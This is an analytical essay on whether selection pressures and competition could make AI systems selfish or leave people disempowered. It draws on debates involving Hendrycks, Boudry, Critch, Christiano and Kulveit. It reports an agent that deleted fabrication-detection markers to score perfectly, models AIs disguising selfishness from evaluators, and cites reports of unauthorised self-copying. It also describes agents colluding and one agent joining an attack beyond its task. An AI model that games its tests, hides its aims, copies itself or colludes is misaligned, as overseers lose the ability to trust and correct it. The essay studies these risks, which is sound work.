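In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their parents' traits with small random changes, and nobody decides which offspring reproduce. They consider AI development less Darwinian because companies borrow features from one another, redesign their systems in large leaps, and choose which ones to release.

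Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AIs with domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, so a harsh contest for survival produced docile animals. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions. In the Price equation, a breeder who refuses to copy lax agents makes the covariance between laxness and reproduction negative, and no later correction is necessary. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is crucial to whether the result will be selfish.

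They don't equate domestication with safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off.

When they wrote, they could point out that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Since then, people have become less directly involved in selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, AI agents rewrite their own code, run the new versions through a test that people chose, and keep the successful changes for later generations without a person selecting each version.

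### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich had drawn a similar distinction, but the two sides disagree about how long breeders can stay in charge.

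The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, gives two reasons to doubt that humans could keep control of evolving AI. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help them escape human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape. Any imperfect control also favours the AIs that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

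Boudry had already made his case to the general public in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He finds it strange that debates about AI risk neglect evolution, a proven way of producing selfish creatures, in favour of instrumental convergence, which rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. But he thinks that whether evolution makes AIs dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In his PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", published in July, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thought that the three scientists had overstated how close it is.

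Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses on average, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but ten million uses would produce about a hundred. Müller and colleagues also cited reports that current AI systems can copy themselves without explicit instruction or authorisation, which could lead from breeding to uncontrolled evolution.

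In a later essay, Boudry replied that breeders have always selected on outward traits, and for millennia did so without any knowledge of genetics. This is a fair answer to the general complaint about opacity, but a weaker one to the worry about rare failures, because a badly bred dog can harm a few people, while a company may run millions of copies of one model. It also does not address the concern that developers select for the same ability that makes control difficult.

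Boudry also denies that current models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether a deception succeeds. This seems too quick, because companies decide which training methods to keep partly by how well users like the results. A method that produces flattering answers can therefore spread even if no individual model gains from flattery. Hendrycks's argument requires only some resemblance between successive systems, and he lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread.

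### Tests and penalties that select for disguise

Breeders of AI depend on tests, and three related papers from November 2026 model what happens when those tests are imperfect. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast populations adjust to a changed environment. In its baseline simulation, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth caused by the change. With learning that offspring inherit, it took 22 generations, and about six when agents also generated and tested a new variant of themselves each time. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, the agents converge on that behaviour just as quickly, and their scores keep improving. Lo and Zhao cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that researchers used to detect fabricated tool use.

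*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines agents that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. In an environment that rewards only completed tasks, copies that always pursue the task take over, but they die out the first time the environment rewards obedience. Agents that learn from human judgements do better, and the longer they have learned, the more task-only training it takes to undo what they learned.

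Another difficulty arises when people punish bad behaviour by restricting how far an AI can spread. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), an AI can serve itself, help people, or serve itself while appearing helpful. Suppose that helping people reduces the number of copies an AI leaves by 10%, that disguise reduces it by 15% and always works, and that evaluators misjudge undisguised AIs one time in ten. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, relative to a self-serving AI that nobody penalises.

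| Share of copies lost as a penalty | Openly self-serving | Helpful | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Under a weak penalty, AIs still benefit from being openly selfish. A severe penalty also falls on helpful AIs that evaluators have misjudged, and AIs that disguise their selfishness then do best. Helpful AIs win only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Better evaluation widens that range. By the same formulas, if evaluators erred one time in twenty, helpful AIs would win even under the maximum penalty.

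Lo and Zhao's model is relevant to an objection from Boudry and Friederich, who said that an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from breeders, so the argument from deception assumes what it should prove. In the model, a disguised variant spreads if it arises by chance and passes the tests, without any AI needing to intend anything. The model cannot show whether such variants arise in practice or how much the disguise disadvantages them.

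### Is a market a breeder?

People decide which commercial AIs to build and release, which resembles breeding, except that no single breeder chooses the overall result. Customers pick the agents that suit them, investors fund what sells, and companies respond to both. Boudry and Friederich mention an intermediate category of Darwin's that fits this rather well, "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals and so change the breed without planning to.

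Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to show that ruthless competition can still make a technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had expected competition to weaken its standards. Hendrycks accepts that markets can have this effect, but it remains an open question whether AI has the features that allowed competition to improve safety.

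A crash harms the passengers themselves, the public hears about it, and investigators can usually find the cause. Regulators can also list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in far more ways than anyone can list. Boudry and Friederich concede that this makes AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why that should favour selfishness.

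Markets probably do select against disobedience. A company will notice an agent that defies its instructions and stop using it, so for this trait market selection works much like selective breeding. But when an agent quietly breaks the law for its owner, the owner may profit while other people are harmed. An agent that is hard to replace also seems successful until someone needs to replace it. Buyers either don't notice traits like these or don't bear the harm, so people have little control over selection for them unless a regulator intervenes. Hendrycks's argument that constraints will be weak is therefore stronger than his argument that AIs will pursue their own survival. Even obedient AIs with no selfish aims could leave people with little influence.

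### Control over replication

Müller and colleagues want people to keep central and complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, and propose banning the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry supports the ban, although he finds their appeal to the precautionary principle unconvincing. He objects that precaution ignores what is lost by forgoing a technology, and blames precaution for deaths from the fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. The ban gives up comparatively little, which may be why both sides can accept it.

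Regulators would still need to know when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system around a model. Assessors would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, and whether it can modify them. They would also check for pressures that favour some versions over others, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computing. Developers would keep records of which version came from which, and would release only agents whose permission to run they can revoke. No agent could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

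These are mostly prohibitions, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. The invented population of strict and lax agents suggests measuring how much faster the lax agents spread and what fraction of them developers catch. Lineage records would help to estimate both.

Hendrycks also recommends designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He accepts that economic and international coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that drives selection. A more modest step is to change incentives, for example by setting fines higher than the profit from breaking the law, so that an agent that is lax about the law loses its advantage.

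Rewards can work too, but only if they go specifically to the AIs that help. When an AI makes everyone richer, its selfish competitors benefit without helping. Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence includes a more selective reward. AIs of one family share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable all of them, and if people restore the helpful ones first, helpfulness serves as insurance. Suppose such failures occur in 2% of AI generations and helping reduces an AI's copies by 10%. If the targeting is perfect and the AIs cannot restore themselves, selection then favours helping 20% of the time.

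That may not be enough for people to thrive, and the incentive can vanish if AIs learn to restore themselves or if people cannot tell which ones helped. The rewards also have to continue. Suppose people start to treat all AIs alike, helping reduces the number of copies an AI leaves by 5%, and fifty AI generations pass within one human generation. Over that human generation, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to selfish ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

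## Can people lose control without a rogue AI?

Hendrycks expects competition to spread AIs that are hard to switch off. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought competition could be fatal even if no AI set out to gain power. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells the story of a "production web".

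One scenario begins with software that advises managers on how to make their companies more profitable. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade mainly with one another because they can close deals faster that way. Eventually they need nothing from outside the group, and they retire their staff on generous terms. People get cheap and plentiful goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. Even company boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or only appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

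Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones give way or fall behind. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls what they share a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a pattern that persists whoever fills the roles and recovers from interruptions. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Anyone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

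Likewise, Critch thinks correcting or shutting down a single AI or company might not stop the production web. He considers the agent and systems models complementary, like chemistry and biology. One possible response, based on the agent model, is to give every AI strong preferences against pushing people aside. Another, based on the systems model, is to ease the competition. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already distinguished accidents and misuse from *structural risk*, which arises from the way a technology changes people's situation and incentives. Critch also asks what keeps a harmful pattern going.

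### Why would the companies stop serving their owners?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human ratings, challenged the story in the comments. He argued that an AI serving a company's shareholders would compete as hard as any rival but would then give the proceeds to the shareholders, who also need oxygen to survive. He asked at which decision such an AI would stop serving them, and why an AI chief executive that saw the danger would not warn its board.

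Critch answered that the board would already have given up the meetings at which it could act on a warning. At first the AI regularly checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop checking. The AI may object that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with its rivals. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the checks, but they fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

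Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his story each board gives it up a little at a time. They disagree partly about what "alignment" means, but also about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people.

Christiano thinks it costs very little. In his example, investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one investor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the fall is only about a third, which helps his case. But an investor who reinvests 80% would lose more than four-fifths of their share. So the answer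 depends on the size of the cost, which neither of them measured.

Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on. He suggested that the parts of rival societies most focused on production would cooperate and overwhelm the rest. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their countries do, since a company that gave its methods to foreign rivals would lose money. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but such ordinary bargains don't give the companies a common aim that conflicts with human survival.

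Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that governments would have the power and motive to intervene. By his figures, China and the United States with its NATO allies and Japan account for roughly 40% of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI and computing. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. Another commenter described a war that could begin despite such advisers, after leaders hand military decisions to AIs that mean well but bargain badly. The AIs recommend automatic threats to deter rivals, and a crisis triggers the threats too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to receive such authority should foresee the danger. Even so, the war is a better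 example than the production web, because it requires only that leaders overestimate what their AIs can do.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, argued that people whose AIs serve them could ask those AIs to design the cooperation. Even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to become one that others could trust. She therefore thought it plausible, pending more research, that aligning individual AIs would be enough. Yudkowsky also expects advanced AIs to be good at making agreements, but fears that the AIs will leave people out of them. Kosoy's proposal avoids this if the AIs represent people, but someone still has to ask for an agreement before the boards abandon their checks, and rivals have to accept it.

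### Small errors and a large exponent

Critch used arithmetic to argue against treating an almost perfectly aligned AI as perfectly aligned. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

This is the probability of avoiding catastrophe only if errors are independent, nobody corrects them and each one is fatal. With one error in 10,000 decisions, a million decisions produce about 100 errors. If people correct 999 of every 1,000 errors in time, the probability that none goes uncorrected is about 90%. If nobody corrects any errors but only one in a million is fatal, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is 99.99%. It is also 99.99% if all the errors have one cause, a hidden flaw that the AI has with probability 0.0001. A shared cause reduces the risk here because a single error is enough to cause catastrophe,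 whereas it increased the risk in the earlier example of four safeguards because a single working safeguard was enough to prevent it.

The production web doesn't depend on random errors, however. The boards' concessions all point in the same direction, and competition discourages any board from reversing them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also warns that rare failures add up over millions of uses, that self-copying AIs can spread a failure, and that competition can favour it. The last two points matter more than the number of uses, because they give reason to doubt that people will correct the failures.

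One commenter thought that Critch and Christiano differed over whether people could keep slightly misaligned AIs in check indefinitely through monitoring and good institutions. Christiano preferred to fix the misalignment itself. He also took slow disasters seriously, and his *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong. In the first, AIs become very good at achieving what people can measure, at the expense of what they really want. In the second, training produces AIs that seek influence, and society suddenly breaks down when these AIs dominate it. Both stories begin with misaligned AI, which Christiano found missing from Critch's explanation.

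### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the concern from companies to whole societies. Nora Ammann, who defended complex-systems research in the dialogue with Habryka, co-wrote it. The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AIs, so an economy or state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions need their work to function, and nobody has seen how institutions behave once that need disappears.

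Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and payments for labour have accounted for about 60% for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AIs do the work instead, companies have less reason to hire people and less to gain from selling to them.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, but AIs that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief alive. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Countries that live on oil revenue partly show what could happen if AI reduced that need, since their rulers depend less on citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could also help police stop a protest before it begins.

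Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to cause losses in the others. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for income, and the government no longer depends on taxing their wages. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for further automation. People might grow richer while losing influence, which would make the loss hard to notice. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer meet their basic needs.

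### Would everyone lose power?

Christiano's question is easy to answer for people who live on wages. A clerk replaced by an AI loses an income and the power to strike, even if the AI serves its owner faithfully. It is harder to explain why owners and heads of government would lose control of AIs that serve them.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how AI could help people seize power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. He agrees that a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs as well. He argues that truthful AIs would warn these leaders, who are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and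 a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment.

Jan Kulveit replied that AIs will mostly serve institutions, not the people nominally in charge of them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI that faithfully served a ministry could leave the minister with only formalities to perform. A commenter objected that British kings lost power partly by force, since their opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II. This weakens the analogy, but Kulveit's distinction between serving an institution and serving the person in charge doesn't depend on the analogy.

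One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that a warning might not be enough. A leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each such bargain would put pressure on others to make one too. A defender of the paper imagined an AI that tells its user that only radical government reform will help, but politely declines to advise on destabilising the government.

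These replies show how leaders could fail despite good advice, but give little reason to think that nearly all of them would. The argument is more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power to a few. Davidson accepts this version and notes that it doesn't require anyone to plan a coup.

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest case for everyone losing power. In it, customers in a crowded market choose AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. These AIs don't seek power, but they aren't fully honest either. Davidson doubts that this partial alignment would last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment. They would probably be either aligned enough to solve the problem or misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

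### Resistance

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risks, which are abrupt catastrophes such as an AI takeover, from *accumulative* risks, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, above all organised resistance. He expects serious social conflict over AI, and thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke it.

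This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, protest and international coordination and explain why each might fail. But their conclusion depends on how strong the resistance would be, which they don't estimate. One recent event suggests governments can still act quickly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. The essay presents this as evidence that institutions are lagging behind AI. The event also shows that a state could still get a leading company to switch off its best models, at a time when few people's livelihoods depended on them.

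### What researchers can measure

In 2026 Anthropic published a study that looked for signs of disempowerment in people's real conversations with its model Claude. Such research can help show whether individuals hand over judgements they ought to make themselves, but it is weak evidence about whole societies. A warehouse worker who has never used a chatbot loses influence when robots take over the warehouse, while a lawyer who consults an AI about everything keeps some influence as long as clients and courts need lawyers. Chatbot conversations also reveal little about how companies hire or how governments police protests.

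Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring institutions directly. Economists could track the proportion of major corporate decisions that AIs make, how much AIs spend without supervision, and AI's share of the economy, separate from the shares of labour and capital. Other possible measures are the proportion of popular culture that people create and the complexity of new laws, which roughly indicates whether citizens can understand them.

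Wages may be a poor early warning. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore not refute the theory, which also makes it difficult to test before the damage is done.

*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* criticises work on gradual disempowerment for concentrating on the relationship between humans and AIs and neglecting the institutions through which societies govern themselves. It examines how AI changes the effort that political participation and persuasion require. Großmann gives the example of public offices that rely on the effort of writing a comment or an application to limit how many they receive. AI can overwhelm these offices by making it easy to send hundreds. Researchers can already study this by counting submissions and measuring delays.

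### Groups of well-behaved agents

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which several AIs work together. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned AIs is not necessarily an aligned group, and cites four studies from 2026. In one, Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, a document of ethical principles. These organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but followed the principles less well. De Marzo and colleagues found that pressure to conform could lead a population of agents to adopt the opposite of the position each agent held by default.

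Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them talk privately. Some began to pursue conflicting goals even though nobody had told them to collude, but their talk of collusion did not always lead to action. Bajaj and colleagues changed a group's decisions by changing only the order in which the agents interacted. Großmann acknowledges that none of the four teams first established that each agent was perfectly aligned. The results therefore can't refute Christiano, who could attribute the failures to faults in individual agents. They do show that a developer can't assume that agents tested separately will behave as well together. During the July 2026 attack, one agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but it continued after noting that its peers were taking part.

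Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide such failures into three types. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals fail to fit their actions together. In *conflict*, their goals differ and they harm one another or bystanders. In *collusion*, they cooperate when people need them not to, for example when one AI is supposed to monitor another. Each type requires a different remedy. Better communication, for example, would help with miscoordination but could make collusion easier.

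*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time, and fear that well-aligned AI agents will similarly lose out to less scrupulous ones. The ten captains harm the whales, but they may serve their owners perfectly, so Christiano's question about disloyal AIs doesn't arise. Bariach and Law point out that AI agents do not yet have harbourmasters, fines or reputations to restrain them, and they want developers to invest as seriously in such restraints as in aligning individual models.

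### What the next researcher should work on

Critch argued that the next researcher to take up existential risk would do more good by studying how AIs, companies and states can bargain with and govern one another than by working on alignment. He still wanted Christiano to continue his alignment work, but he thought one more person would add little because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their AIs do what they want. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to do this.

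Christiano pointed out that in Critch's story these companies try and fail, which suggests that they need more help with alignment. He agreed that better cooperation was valuable, but was sceptical of most of the technical work Critch recommended, such as training groups of AIs together or designing voting procedures by computer. He thought researchers could generally learn more from how people and institutions already coordinate. Shulman added that aligned AIs could later do much of the technical work on cooperation themselves. He thought it was more urgent for people to coordinate while they are still developing AI.

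Davidson would postpone most work on gradual disempowerment because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond. Waiting is reasonable for research whose results nobody can use yet, but riskier for laws and international agreements, which take years to negotiate and become harder to pass as the companies they would restrain grow richer.

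Others think the current balance is badly wrong. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), the announcement of a public discussion, contrasts the billions spent on aligning AI with the "almost nothing" spent on preparing institutions for it. It does not break down these sums, and a large total would not show that adding an alignment researcher is less useful than adding an expert on institutions. Großmann wants governments and companies to invest in resilience now, because a complete solution to alignment may never come.

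Critch's case for moving researchers depends on companies solving alignment without them. His worry about competition is a reason to doubt they will, since a company in a hurry may settle for an AI that is reliable enough to sell. But more alignment research will not by itself persuade such a company to wait for the results. Someone also has to work out an agreement that its rivals would accept and outsiders could verify. Shulman's point is a reason to start with the companies and governments that are building AI now.
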